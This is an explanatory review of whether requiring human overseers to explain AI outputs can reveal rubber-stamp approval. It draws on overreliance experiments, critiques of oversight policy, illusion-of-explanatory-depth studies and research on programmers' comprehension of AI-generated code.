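# Can requiring overseers to explain AI outputs expose rubber-stamp approval?

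## What rubber-stamp approval is and what an explanation could show

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people check what AI systems produce and step in when something is wrong. For example, a programmer reviews code that a language model wrote before it goes into a product, or a caseworker confirms or overrules an AI system's recommended decision on a benefit claim. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, describes the aim as reducing risk sufficiently, which means detecting errors, malfunctions and inadequate outputs.

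An overseer is a person who must approve an AI output before anyone uses it. The artifact is the output the overseer must judge, such as code, a report, a proof or a recommended decision. Rubber-stamp approval is approval from an overseer who doesn't understand the artifact well enough to notice if it were wrong.

That definition doesn't depend on how quickly the overseer approves or on whether the artifact is correct. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, a paper on how people delegate work to AI agents, points out that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation. An overseer who approves a correct artifact has still rubber-stamped it if they would have approved a broken one just as easily. Lumbroso's own definition of a rubber stamp, "approval invariant to content", rests on the same idea. A related and better-studied problem is overreliance, which means accepting AI output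 that is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat it as a behaviour rather than an attitude, so a programmer who accepts code with a security hole has overrelied, whatever they felt about the model. Anyone who knows the right answer can count cases of overreliance by watching what people do. Rubber stamps are harder to count because, when the AI is usually right, most rubber-stamped artifacts are fine and no error follows.

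Under an explanation requirement, an approval counts only once the overseer has explained the AI output in their own words. Some versions are software, such as an explanation gate, which blocks the output until the user's explanation passes a grader that may be a language model. The requirement is appealing because explaining an output seems to take some understanding, whereas someone can click "approve" with none.

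### How readily people adopt wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. The experimenters had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random, with a short rationale each time. People opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

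That figure somewhat overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one many people reach unaided, and the group without AI got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. Accuracy is the fairer measure. People scored 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which is about 14 points below the group without AI. People with the chatbot also rated their confidence 11.7 points higher than people without it, although about half of its answers were faulty, and those who had seen more faulty answers were not reliably less confident.

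*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used harder and more varied questions. Complementarity is the hope that people and AI together do better than either alone. The researchers assembled 1,886 questions, ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deceptive AI assistants, and collected answers from paid lay raters and from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. They then selected the questions on which the model was least confident, where a person's judgement ought to matter most, and showed raters the model's two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. Their analysis covers 122 of these questions, of which the model got 46 right and 76 wrong.

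| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters' accuracy without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Raters' accuracy with the two suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| How often raters adopted a suggestion | 77.0% | 61.0% |

The gain on the left is unlikely to be chance, but the gain on the right could be. On the questions the model got wrong, raters who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time, against 28.9% for those who rejected it. Adopters could still be right because raters saw two candidates, and the second was sometimes correct. Multiplying the rates shows that raters adopted a wrong suggestion in a little under half of all responses on those 76 questions.

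Someone who approves regardless of content would adopt right and wrong suggestions equally often, so the difference between the two adoption rates is more informative than either rate alone. Xu and colleagues' raters adopted right suggestions 16 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Shaw and Nave's participants followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice about 13 points less often. People in both studies distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones a little, but far less than oversight needs.

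These results measure adoption by lay people with no stake in a real product, and adoption is only a proxy for missing understanding. On questions that unaided raters answered correctly only 19.3% of the time, many people must have tried honestly and failed. Most raters who rejected bad suggestions then gave wrong answers of their own, but that would matter less in an approval job, because an overseer has to notice that something is wrong and need not supply the right answer. Any overseer from this population could also add only a limited amount. Across the main test set, the model answered 68.9% of questions correctly and the raters, by majority vote, 49.9%. The raters were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Raters with expert knowledge might perform quite differently, as Xu and colleagues say.

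### Rules that ask only for a human

The most influential case against relying on human overseers comes from policy research. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on how officials should supervise algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines. Fourteen stress that officials have discretion to overrule the algorithm. Seven go further and ask for "meaningful" human involvement.

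Green objects that any nominal human satisfies the "solely" rules, so they reward an agency for adding a person who just clicks to approve. The drafters of the "meaningful" rules anticipated this problem, and guidance from the UK's data protection regulator states that a rubber stamp does not turn an automated decision into a human one. But none of the seven documents supplies a standard for telling a rubber stamp from a human decision. Green argues that people mostly cannot do the supervising these policies require, and that the appearance of supervision makes a flawed algorithm look safe and shifts the blame for its errors onto front-line staff.

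The rate at which a human agrees with an algorithm is a poor test for rubber-stamping, although two of the guidance documents hint at using it when they say to treat a decision as automated if the human hardly ever disagrees. An overseer who agrees 98% of the time with a system that is right 98% of the time may be doing the job well, and one who rejects outputs at random could still produce a respectable override rate. Green's evidence suggests that something close to random rejection does happen. For example, judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and Green counts the higher detention rates that followed among the harms of discretion.

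Green's argument may apply less well outside government, because much of the evidence concerns risk scores and similar predictions that nobody can check at the moment of decision. An overseer can run code, however, and a reader can follow a proof line by line. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The article allows that better designs may be possible, and Green thinks researchers should evaluate several practices, including an existing rule that requires written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. That rule requires reasons only from overseers who disagree with the machine, while an explanation requirement for approvals would also require them from overseers who agree.

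### Not knowing and not looking

People rubber-stamp for different reasons. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation to see what needs doing, the self-control to follow through, and the intention to do the job properly. An overseer with the power to reject an artifact may still rubber-stamp it because any of the other three is missing.

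An overconfident overseer means well and pays attention, but lacks the knowledge to understand the output and doesn't realize it. For example, they might follow each line of an AI-written function and come away satisfied, having misunderstood it. People generally think they understand how things work better than their explanations show, a tendency psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. A careless overseer approves a change without reading it, perhaps because forty others are waiting. This may be a sensible response to an impossible workload, or to a job so dull that a normal mind wanders, as Sterz and colleagues say of a person monitoring self-driving cars. Careless overseers know that they do not understand the artifact, as do people who read it, got lost, and approved it anyway to meet a deadline.

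A requirement to explain would have to work on these overseers in different ways. It could help overconfident overseers when they get stuck, for example when they start a sentence about how the function handles an empty list and find they cannot finish it. That could help even if nobody ever read the explanation. The threat of being caught should do little, because they expect to pass. The risk is that they write a fluent but wrong explanation without getting stuck, and become more certain than before.

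Careless overseers who can't explain an output learn nothing from the failure, because they already know they haven't read it carefully. The requirement can change their behaviour only by making it more worthwhile to read the output than to bluff, so someone or something must grade the explanations, and bluffing must be hard. If an overseer can paste in the AI's summary of its own work, the requirement only adds thirty seconds to the approval.

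How many overseers fit each pattern is an open question. Shaw and Nave's confidence figures fit the overconfident pattern, and Ibrahim and colleagues report that researchers across several fields regard overreliance as typically unintentional. Xu and colleagues found signs of the other pattern when they looked at individual questions. On tedious questions that a careful person could answer alone, raters seemed to use the AI's suggestion to avoid the work. But none of these studies was designed to distinguish people who had checked and been fooled from people who had never checked.

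### Detecting, creating and deterring

Advocates of explanation requirements tend to promise several benefits at once. A requirement might reveal that an overseer doesn't understand an output, because a grader can fail the explanation. It might also help the overseer understand the output by making them work out an explanation. Explaining material to oneself while studying, which educational psychologists call self-explanation, tends to improve learning. Finally, a requirement might deter careless approval, because people who expect to explain an output read it before approving it.

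Requiring explanations could teach overseers, detect rubber-stamping or deter it, and each effect could occur without the others. A requirement that teaches very well may detect nobody, because everyone understands the output by the end and passes. An oral examination might reliably detect ignorance without teaching anything. Announcing the requirement could be enough to deter rubber-stamping, even if the explanations were too bland for a grader to learn anything from them.

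Each claim also needs a different experiment to settle it. To test detection, a researcher checks whether the verdict on each person's explanation agrees with a separate measure of what that person understood. To test creation, the researcher randomly assigns people to explain or not and compares the groups afterwards. To test deterrence cleanly, the researcher tells half of the reviewers that they may have to explain their approvals, asks none of them to do it, and compares how carefully the two halves reviewed.

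*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports a trial with 78 novice programmers. Of those who had worked behind an explanation gate, 39% failed a later repair task without AI, compared with 77% of those who had used AI without restrictions. This suggests that the gate created understanding, scared people into reading, or both. Because the trial compared groups, the result doesn't show whether the gate passed and failed the right individuals.

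Research from outside the explanation literature hints that rubber-stamping can be deterred. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for accuracy and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of the work by Wharton Executive Education, part of the researchers' own business school, reports that these people were far more likely to question and override wrong advice. Faulty advice still lowered their accuracy. So some uncritical acceptance does respond to stakes, though the experiment combined payment with feedback and required no explanations. Most overseers also don't get feedback within seconds, as these participants did.

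Requiring an explanation can also create the understanding whose absence it is meant to detect, which makes rubber-stamping harder to detect. Suppose an overseer approves an output without understanding it, then works it out while writing the required explanation, and passes. This protects against bad outputs, provided that the overseer can still withdraw the approval. But the pass reflects the overseer's understanding after explaining, so it doesn't show whether they understood the output when they approved it.

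### Explaining, justifying and answering questions

"Explain your approval" can mean at least three things, which an example can help distinguish. Suppose an AI writes a function that splits a restaurant bill equally and rounds each share to the nearest cent. The function has a fault. When three diners split a $10.00 bill, it returns $3.33 for each of them, which leaves one cent unpaid.

An overseer asked how the artifact works might write, "It divides the total by the number of people, rounds each share to two decimals and returns the list." This is accurate, and a grader checking it against the code would pass it, but the overseer has missed the fault. Describing a mechanism accurately and noticing what is wrong with it are related abilities, but an overseer can do the first without the second, most easily when the description covers only what each line does.

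A justification gives reasons for accepting or rejecting the artifact: "The automated tests pass, the function is short, and the model has been reliable on jobs like this." These may be good reasons, and a manager with two hundred functions to approve might be right to act on them. But an approver can give them without reading the code, so they are poor evidence of understanding. Lumbroso also worries that when people give reasons after a decision, to an audience whose expectations they know, those reasons can rationalise the decision as readily as constrain it. This worry applies to an approver who is asked for an explanation after clicking "approve".

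Overseers could also be asked specific questions, such as "What do the shares add up to for $10.00 and three people?" They can't answer this by paraphrasing, and anyone who works out the answer will see the missing cent. But whoever writes the question must either understand the function or already suspect the fault. The question also directs the overseer to the problem, so a correct answer shows that they can follow the code when someone points them to the right spot, but not that they would have looked there on their own.

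So a finding that people reveal their ignorance when they explain a mechanism does not apply to a form that asks for a justification, and a finding about oral questioning is weak evidence about answers typed into a text box.

### Measuring whether the requirement works

Two numbers describe how well an explanation requirement detects rubber stamps. The detection rate is the share of rubber-stamp approvals that it flags. Among overseers who understand the artifact, the false alarm rate is the share whose explanations fail anyway, perhaps because they write badly, are working in a second language, or thought the answer too obvious to spell out. Both rates are needed to judge the requirement, because a grader that fails everybody has a perfect detection rate but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

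Working out either number takes a test of understanding that is independent of the explanation. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because the only evidence that the overseer understood is that the explanation was good. More sophisticated grading does not solve this. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of people using GitHub's Copilot coding assistant, describes classroom research in which students explain a piece of code in plain language and a language model tries to rebuild the code from their explanation. This checks whether the explanation is complete but not where it came from, so a student who had copied one from a chatbot would score very well. The Copilot study itself more usefully tested participants' comprehension directly, once they had finished a programming task in an existing codebase.

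One independent test is to plant a known error in an artifact and see whether the overseer notices it. This test is the closest to the overseer's actual job, and Langer and colleagues also list detecting and overriding erroneous outputs among the measures of effective oversight. Other researchers ask people to repair a fault without AI help, or to predict what the artifact will do in a case they have not seen. Lumbroso proposes a version of the prediction test for auditing AI agents. A second reader uses the agent's recorded reasons to predict whether its choice would change if the task changed in a stated way, and the auditor then changes the task to check the prediction. An overseer could similarly predict what a function will return for a given input, then run it.

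All of these tests are imperfect. A planted error shows only whether someone noticed that particular fault. A repair task requires coding skill as well as understanding, so people who could have spotted a problem and called for help, but not fixed it, score too low. A detection rate therefore depends on the test used, and the same explanation requirement could have a rate of 80% when judged against a repair task and a much lower one against planted errors.

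In a hypothetical example not drawn from any study, 300 of 1,000 approvals are rubber stamps. If requiring explanations catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the other 700, it correctly flags 240 approvals and wrongly flags 140.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubber stamps | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Approvals with understanding | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| All approvals | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

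The requirement flags 380 people, 240 of them (63%) correctly. Of the 620 approvals that pass, 60 are rubber stamps, so the share of rubber stamps falls from 30% of all approvals to about 10% of those that pass. This is a real improvement, but the requirement also wrongly flags 140 competent people as not understanding their own work.

If p is the share of rubber stamps among all approvals, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

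pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

and the share of rubber stamps among the approvals that pass is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

The first formula depends heavily on p. If the same requirement is applied to a careful team, where only 50 in 1,000 approvals are rubber stamps, it flags 40 of those and 190 approvals by people who understood. That makes 83% of its flags wrong, and the team will probably stop taking them seriously. The second formula shows that the requirement achieves nothing when d equals f. If rubber stamps are 30% of approvals and the requirement flags half of them and half of everything else, they are still 30% of what passes.

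The drop from 30% to 10% also assumes that flagged approvals stay blocked until the overseer understands, but many gates let people try again. If all 140 flagged competent overseers pass on a second attempt, and half of the 240 flagged rubber-stampers pass without having learned anything, then 180 of the 880 approvals that get through are rubber stamps. That is about 20%, so retries undo about half of the drop.

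The 80% detection rate is an average over people who rubber-stamp for different reasons. Suppose that 200 of the 300 rubber stamps come from careless overseers and 100 from overconfident ones. The requirement catches 95% of the careless, whose bluffed explanations have little substance, but only 50% of the overconfident, who write with conviction about an output they have misread. It therefore catches 190 plus 50, the same total of 240. Of the 60 it misses, 50 come from people who sincerely believe they understand. In a workplace with 100 careless and 200 overconfident rubber stamps, the same requirement would catch 195 of the 300, or 65%.

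## Experiments on people who overrate their own understanding

An overconfident overseer approves an artifact while sincerely believing that they understand it. Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake since the early 2000s, mostly using devices such as zippers and helicopters. Their experiments are the main reason to hope that an overseer who tries to write an explanation will notice what they don't know.

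### Rate, explain, rate again

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gave the illusion of explanatory depth its name in 2002. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, and Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, both describe the procedure, which went like this:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale by looking at examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
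2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step account of how four of the items work, and rated their understanding again.
4. They answered a diagnostic question about each of the four, which they could get right only if they knew the mechanism, and gave another rating.
5. They read a short expert explanation and, in its light, re-rated the understanding they had had before reading it.
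6. They rated how well they understood the item now.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz repeated the procedure, and one of their diagnostic questions asked how pulling the handle of a manual air pump causes air to enter the chamber. Someone can write a vague paragraph about air pumps and feel satisfied with it, but that question is harder to answer vaguely. The expert account then shows them what they left out.

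People rated their own understanding lower after explaining than before. Gaviria and Corredor cite an effect size of 0.49 standard deviations, which other researchers calculated from two of the original studies. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating after explaining would be at about the 31st percentile of the ratings before.

To check whether people overrate all their knowledge, Rozenblit and Keil repeated the exercise with facts such as the names of capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, and stories such as the plots of films. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz report that the drop was absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories. One plausible reason is that people can tell instantly whether they know the name of a capital city, whereas a half-remembered mechanism feels much like a whole one until they try to connect the parts.

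AI output includes all of these kinds of content. Code and proofs resemble mechanisms because each step has to produce the next, while a list of dates in a report resembles the capital cities. If the laboratory results carry over, overseers will probably overrate their understanding most when they review code, proofs and causal analyses.

Expertise may not protect overseers from overrating their own understanding. Gaviria and Corredor describe research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as object-oriented programming, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. This matters for oversight because organisations usually choose overseers for their training in the relevant field.

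Rozenblit and Keil warned some participants that they would be tested. These participants rated their understanding more modestly at the start, but still too highly. In a passage quoted by the blog Skeptophilia, Rozenblit and Keil report that the drop in ratings was smaller but still statistically significant. Overseers who know that they must explain an artifact may likewise overrate their understanding less at the start, but probably still too much.

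### Scoring the errors directly

A fall in self-ratings shows that people changed their minds about how well they understood, but not that either rating was accurate. In 2006, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool used a more objective test, asking people to complete a sketch of a bicycle.

Participants had to complete a sketch of a bicycle that lacked the pedals, the chain and part of the frame. The experimenter counted only mistakes that would stop a bicycle from working properly, such as a frame that joins the front wheel to the back wheel, which makes steering impossible. Almost all of the participants had learned to ride. In a first group of 81 people who were not cycling experts, 44% made at least one such mistake, most often by running the chain around both wheels. When they only had to choose the right picture out of four, 40% still made a mistake, so poor drawing was not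 the cause. Telling a second group of 94 to think about what the pedals and chain do before drawing did not reduce the errors. Among 68 cycling experts, 9% made a drawing error.

People rated their knowledge of bicycles before and after a drawing task, which they did without feedback. The average rating on a seven-point scale fell from 4.6 to 4.5 in the first group and from 4.2 to 4.0 in the second, changes small enough to be chance, and rose from 5.4 to 5.6 among the experts. These averages moved in the right direction, but the ratings did not become much better at distinguishing people who made few errors from those who made many. The correlation between a person's rating and their number of errors went from −0.43 to −0.48 in the first group, from −0.36 to −0.32 in the second, and from −0.35 to −0.29 among the experts. A correlation of −1 would mean that ratings tracked errors perfectly,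 so people judged themselves about as poorly after the task as before. Writing an explanation might improve self-ratings more than drawing without feedback did.

In another of the bicycle experiments, 58 non-experts could look at a real bicycle while they drew, and only 16% made an error. Participants in Rozenblit and Keil's procedure worked from memory, whereas an overseer usually has the AI's output on the screen. Someone who can look at code while explaining it will get stuck less often. Sometimes this is because they are working the code out as they go, which is the purpose of the requirement. But they may also just be copying down what they see, as the non-experts could have done with the bicycle.

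### How the question is worded

The most useful experiment for anyone drafting an explanation requirement is in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013). Participants either explained in detail how a complex policy works or listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Those who explained how the policy works then claimed to understand it less well than before, and their attitudes became more moderate. Listing reasons had neither effect.

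The result about attitudes has not held up. In 2021, Crawford and Ruscio reported three preregistered close replications in which asking people to explain complex policies did not make them more moderate. This matters for oversight because approving an artifact is a decision, as supporting a policy is, and a person can discover that they understand something less well than they thought and still make the same decision about it. The fall in claimed understanding has held up better, and many later experiments have reproduced it.

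Approval forms often request reasons, with questions such as "Why should we accept this change?" Fernbach and colleagues' result suggests that answering such a question won't change the overseer's confidence. Overseers who haven't followed the code are more likely to notice this if they have to explain the mechanism, for example by answering "How does the function get from the total to the list of shares?" about the function that splits a restaurant bill.

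The wording of the first rating question also affects how far ratings fall after people try to explain an item. Rozenblit and Keil had asked people how well they felt they understood each item. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that many people took this to mean what the device is for and how to use it, and realised only when they had to explain it that the experimenters meant its inner workings. They tested this with 83 students, a zipper and an air pump. Half of the instructions were for a general rating, as in the original study, and half were for a rating of how well people understood the physical and mechanical workings. The specific wording reduced the drop by 0.60 standard deviations, and removed it altogether for the air pump. So part of the drop comes from people interpreting the question differently the second time.

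Zemla and Corral (2024) removed the explanation task in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*. They had 329 students rate their understanding of 41 devices, including a stapler, a desk fan and an air fryer. Half of the students saw a picture of each device intact, and half saw it opened up or taken apart. The average rating was 5.37 when the devices were intact and 4.22 when their parts were visible.

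Unfamiliar parts in the pictures might have embarrassed people into lowering their ratings, so Zemla and Corral ran a second experiment without pictures. Before each rating, some of the 381 students judged whether an unrelated statement about a mechanism was true, for example that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. Others judged statements about what things are for, and a control group judged none. The mechanism group rated their understanding of the devices at 4.84 on average, compared with 5.10 for the purpose group and 5.11 for the control group. The effect was much smaller than with pictures but appeared for most of the devices. Zemla and Corral admit that the statements about mechanisms were also harder, and that people may have lowered their ratings because difficult questions made them less confident in general.

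In an experiment that Zemla and Corral describe, people were better calibrated about their own understanding when researchers asked how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work than when they asked how a ballpoint pen works. Designers of approval forms could easily apply this by asking "How do the parts of this function produce its result?" instead of "Do you understand this function?" The first question should make people more modest about their understanding, even before they write an explanation. Zemla and Corral did not test for any effect on what people do next, such as seeking more information, so the modesty may not lead anyone to check the function more carefully.

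### How little belongs to the item explained

In the usual account of the illusion, explaining a zipper reveals the gaps in a person's knowledge of zippers. An explanation requirement depends on something like this account, because it is meant to make overseers doubt only the outputs they don't understand. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) tested the account with a small change to the procedure. People rated their understanding of six items and explained one, as before, but then re-rated all six.

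In the first experiment, 240 people recruited online rated how well they understood six mechanical devices, among them a zipper, a piano key and a quartz watch. After they explained how one device worked, their rating for that device fell by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, and their ratings for the other five fell by 0.54. The drop in the other ratings did not depend on how similar people thought the devices were, so explaining a zipper lowered ratings for piano keys about as much as for sewing machines.

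Being asked the same question twice could itself lower people's ratings, since they may assume that the experimenter thinks their first answer was too high. The second experiment therefore had a control group, who typed out a dull paragraph describing a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The instructions before both ratings also defined "understanding" as being able to give a full causal account. The third experiment kept these changes and covered two devices, two natural phenomena (snow and earthquakes) and two economic questions (trade with China and legal immigration). The average falls in self-rated understanding were as follows.

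| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item the person explained | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Items the person did not explain | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| All items, after copying text | no control group | 0.19 | 0.15 |

With a control group, the drop for the explained item splits into three parts. Let c be the drop after copying text, which needs no explaining. Let g be the extra drop that explaining causes in items the person did not explain, which is the general loss of confidence. Let s be whatever is left, the loss specific to the item explained. The total is c + g + s, and the table gives

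Experiment 2: 0.36 = 0.19 + 0.25 − 0.08

Experiment 3: 0.21 = 0.15 + 0.27 − 0.21

About half of the drop in Experiment 2, and about 70% of it in Experiment 3, would have happened even if people had spent the time copying out a description of a bedroom. The rest was a general loss of confidence in their understanding of everything on the list. In both experiments, this loss was slightly smaller for the item people had explained, so the part of the drop specific to that item was below zero.

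Meyers and colleagues warn against reading much into that last difference. The explained item contributes only one rating per person, so its average is noisier, and the pattern varied between items. In Experiment 3, people who explained how a speedometer works or how snow forms raised their rating of that item slightly and lowered their ratings of the others. A safe conclusion is that, on average, explaining an item lowered its rating no more than explaining something else did.

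An average can hide individual changes that cancel out. If one person discovers that they can explain snow and another discovers that they can't, the first person's rating should rise and the second's should fall. Oversight needs this kind of item-specific effect. To find it, a researcher would have to compare each person's change in rating with the quality of their written explanation. The bicycle correlations barely changed, which is a discouraging sign, but they come from a different task.

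In both experiments with a control group, fewer people finished in the explaining group than in the copying group (156 against 172, then 119 against 145), probably because some quit when they saw that they had to write an explanation. Those who stayed may be more reflective than average, which could have contributed to the effects. Meyers and colleagues reply that this objection predicts larger effects in the third experiment, where the imbalance was larger, but the effects there were smaller. They also discuss an unpublished 2015 manuscript by Roeder and Nelson, which found that explaining one thing lowers ratings of others but had no control group. In one of its experiments, explaining how to boil an egg could lower people's ratings of other things about as much. Most people can explain how to boil an egg, so people may come to doubt their understanding of other things even without failing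 to explain the first.

Item-specific doubt helps an overseer decide which output to recheck, and general doubt does not. For example, an overseer might have two AI-written functions to approve, one they understand and one they have misread, and feel equally sure of both, at 6 out of 7. If explaining produces item-specific doubt, their confidence might stay at 6 for the function they understand and fall to 4 for the one they misread. If it produces only general doubt, both ratings might fall to 5.5. The overseer may then send both back or approve both, but their confidence doesn't help them choose between the two. General doubt makes an overseer reject more of everything, so false alarms rise along with detections.

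Someone who struggled to explain one change might doubt their understanding more generally and read the next twenty more carefully. A team could then benefit from requiring explanations for only a few changes. But Meyers and colleagues re-tested only items that people had rated before they explained anything. They expect the effect to fade quickly and suspect that it would not carry over to items introduced after the explanation, which would include each new artifact an overseer reviews.

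Doubt can also make people more willing to defer, which could weaken oversight. *Inducing Feelings of Ignorance Makes People More Receptive to Expert (Economist) Opinion* (Meyers, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) reports earlier experiments by some of the same researchers. People who had failed to explain an economic issue revised their opinions more when they heard a consensus attributed to professional economists than when it was attributed to members of the public. Trying to explain something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off, had the same effect. Deferring to economists about trade is sensible, but a feeling of ignorance could also make overseers who regard the AI as the expert more willing to accept its output. Although none of these experiments tested that, it seems a serious possibility for overseers who already know that the model usually outperforms them.

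### Programmers and the code they make with AI

Nearly all of this evidence concerns devices and policies that people have known about for years. Someone who has just received an output from an AI system might overrate their understanding even more. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, argues that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and that these illusions will grow as access becomes easier. Zemla and Corral review earlier experiments that give the idea some support. People thought they understood things better when they had access to the internet, and when they heard that scientists understood those things.

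Chromik and colleagues extended research on the illusion to AI in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. They gave people without technical training explanations of individual predictions by a machine-learning model. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding. The study concerned how well people understand an AI system, whereas an overseer needs to understand its output, which is often simpler.

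Studies of programmers come closer. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, summarise several before reporting their own. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, and those with AI help scored lower on a comprehension quiz afterwards, especially if they had delegated the coding. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between developers with and without AI, but they had only 21 participants, too few to rule out a moderate difference. The developers in that study who let the AI lead did well only while they had it, and struggled when they had to understand the code or transfer what they had learned. Balepur and colleagues studied 54 students who built a website with either a chatbot or a coding agent, which does more of the work unprompted. Those who used the agent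 did substantially worse on questions about their own code.

These results show that AI help can leave people with less understanding, which is different from overrating their understanding. A developer who expects to score 50% on a quiz and does so has not overrated their understanding. To detect overrating, a researcher needs both a self-rating and a separate test.

Oertel and colleagues measured both how well people thought they understood code and how well they could find faults in it. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short Java method alone and another with a chatbot, and read the description of a third without writing it. The researchers told them the study was about code quality, efficiency and how developers interact with AI tools, so that nobody would study the code unusually hard. Participants then rated how well they understood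 each solution on a five-point scale. Finally, the experimenter planted four faults in each participant's two pieces of code, and five in the code they had never seen, and asked them to find the faults without running the code.

| | Code they wrote | Code made with AI | Unseen code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors found | 124 of 140 (88.5%) | 112 of 140 (80%) | 117 of 175 (66.9%) |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
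| Correct lines wrongly marked as faulty | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| Average self-rating, out of 5 | 4.7 | 4.3 | not asked |

Participants understood code made with AI less well than their own but much better than a stranger's. After adjusting for experience and other differences, Oertel and colleagues estimate that people needed 32.5 seconds per fault in their own code, 41.6 in AI-assisted code and 87.2 in unseen code. People evidently learn something about the code by prompting a chatbot, judging the reply and fitting it into a project. Working this way also took much less time than writing the code themselves, about 14 and a half minutes compared with nearly 25.

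Part of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they found 59.3% of the faults in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in the AI-assisted code. Remembering that a line used to have a plus sign helps people find a planted error, but it doesn't help them find an error that the AI made from the start. Overseers have to find errors of the second kind, so the experiment probably overstates how well they would do on code they have handled before.

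The developers rated their understanding lower for the AI-assisted code, so as a group they were aware of the difference. Their ratings were also somewhat informative, since each extra point went with about 20% less time per fault (uncertainty range 1% to 35%). When the researchers revealed the purpose of the study at the end, every participant they interviewed agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than code they write. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence because, as Oertel and colleagues acknowledge, the participants knew by then what the researchers were looking for.

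Individual participants showed this awareness less consistently. Of the 33 people whose ratings the researchers obtained, 12 said they understood their own code better, 18 rated their understanding of both pieces the same, and 3 said they understood the AI-assisted code better. More than half therefore reported no disadvantage with the AI-assisted code, though some of them may have been right, since each piece of code was a single method of modest size. Seventeen of the 33 gave their understanding of the AI-assisted code the highest possible rating.

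Comparing a rating of 4.3 out of 5 with the 80% of faults found can't show whether people overrated their understanding, because no point on the scale corresponds to a number of faults. Rozenblit and Keil's kind of evidence would be a fall in people's ratings after they had searched for the faults, but Oertel and colleagues asked for ratings only before the search. Their findings are still more encouraging than Shaw and Nave's result with reasoning puzzles, where people with a chatbot felt more confident even though about half of its answers were faulty. Unlike the puzzle solvers, developers have daily experience of code that looked right but failed.

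The conditions also kept the developers unusually involved. Their chatbot ran on a modest open model, Qwen3-32B. When the researchers gave it only the description of one of the three tasks, its first answer was wrong in all ten trials, and a developer who has to fix the output learns about it. In an unplanned analysis by Oertel and colleagues, people took longer to find faults if they had pasted more of the task description into their prompts and kept more of the generated lines. That style of work is closer to what a capable coding agent encourages, but the experiment did not cover agents.

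In the interviews, ten participants said they had checked the AI-assisted code only superficially. One described accepting it as soon as the tests passed and called any trouble "a problem for my future self". Because these participants knew they had not checked carefully, they resemble careless overseers more than overconfident ones.

### Who notices the gap

The rate-and-explain experiments measure what participants report about themselves. For example, a participant writes three sentences about a zipper, feels less sure, and lowers their self-rating from 5 to 4. To catch a rubber stamp, a grader would have to fail the explanation based on the text alone, without seeing the writer's doubt. An overseer who loses confidence while writing may still produce a fluent paragraph and pass, while one who understands the code may write badly and fail without losing any confidence. Even large drops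 in self-rating therefore can't be converted into a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

These experiments support a narrower hope, that some overseers will notice they don't understand an output and stop themselves from approving it. Even this depends on whether they act on the doubt. Laboratory volunteers lose nothing by lowering their rating of their own understanding, but an overseer who admits to not understanding an output has to go back and read it, perhaps with a deadline an hour away, and may have to tell a colleague that the work will be late.

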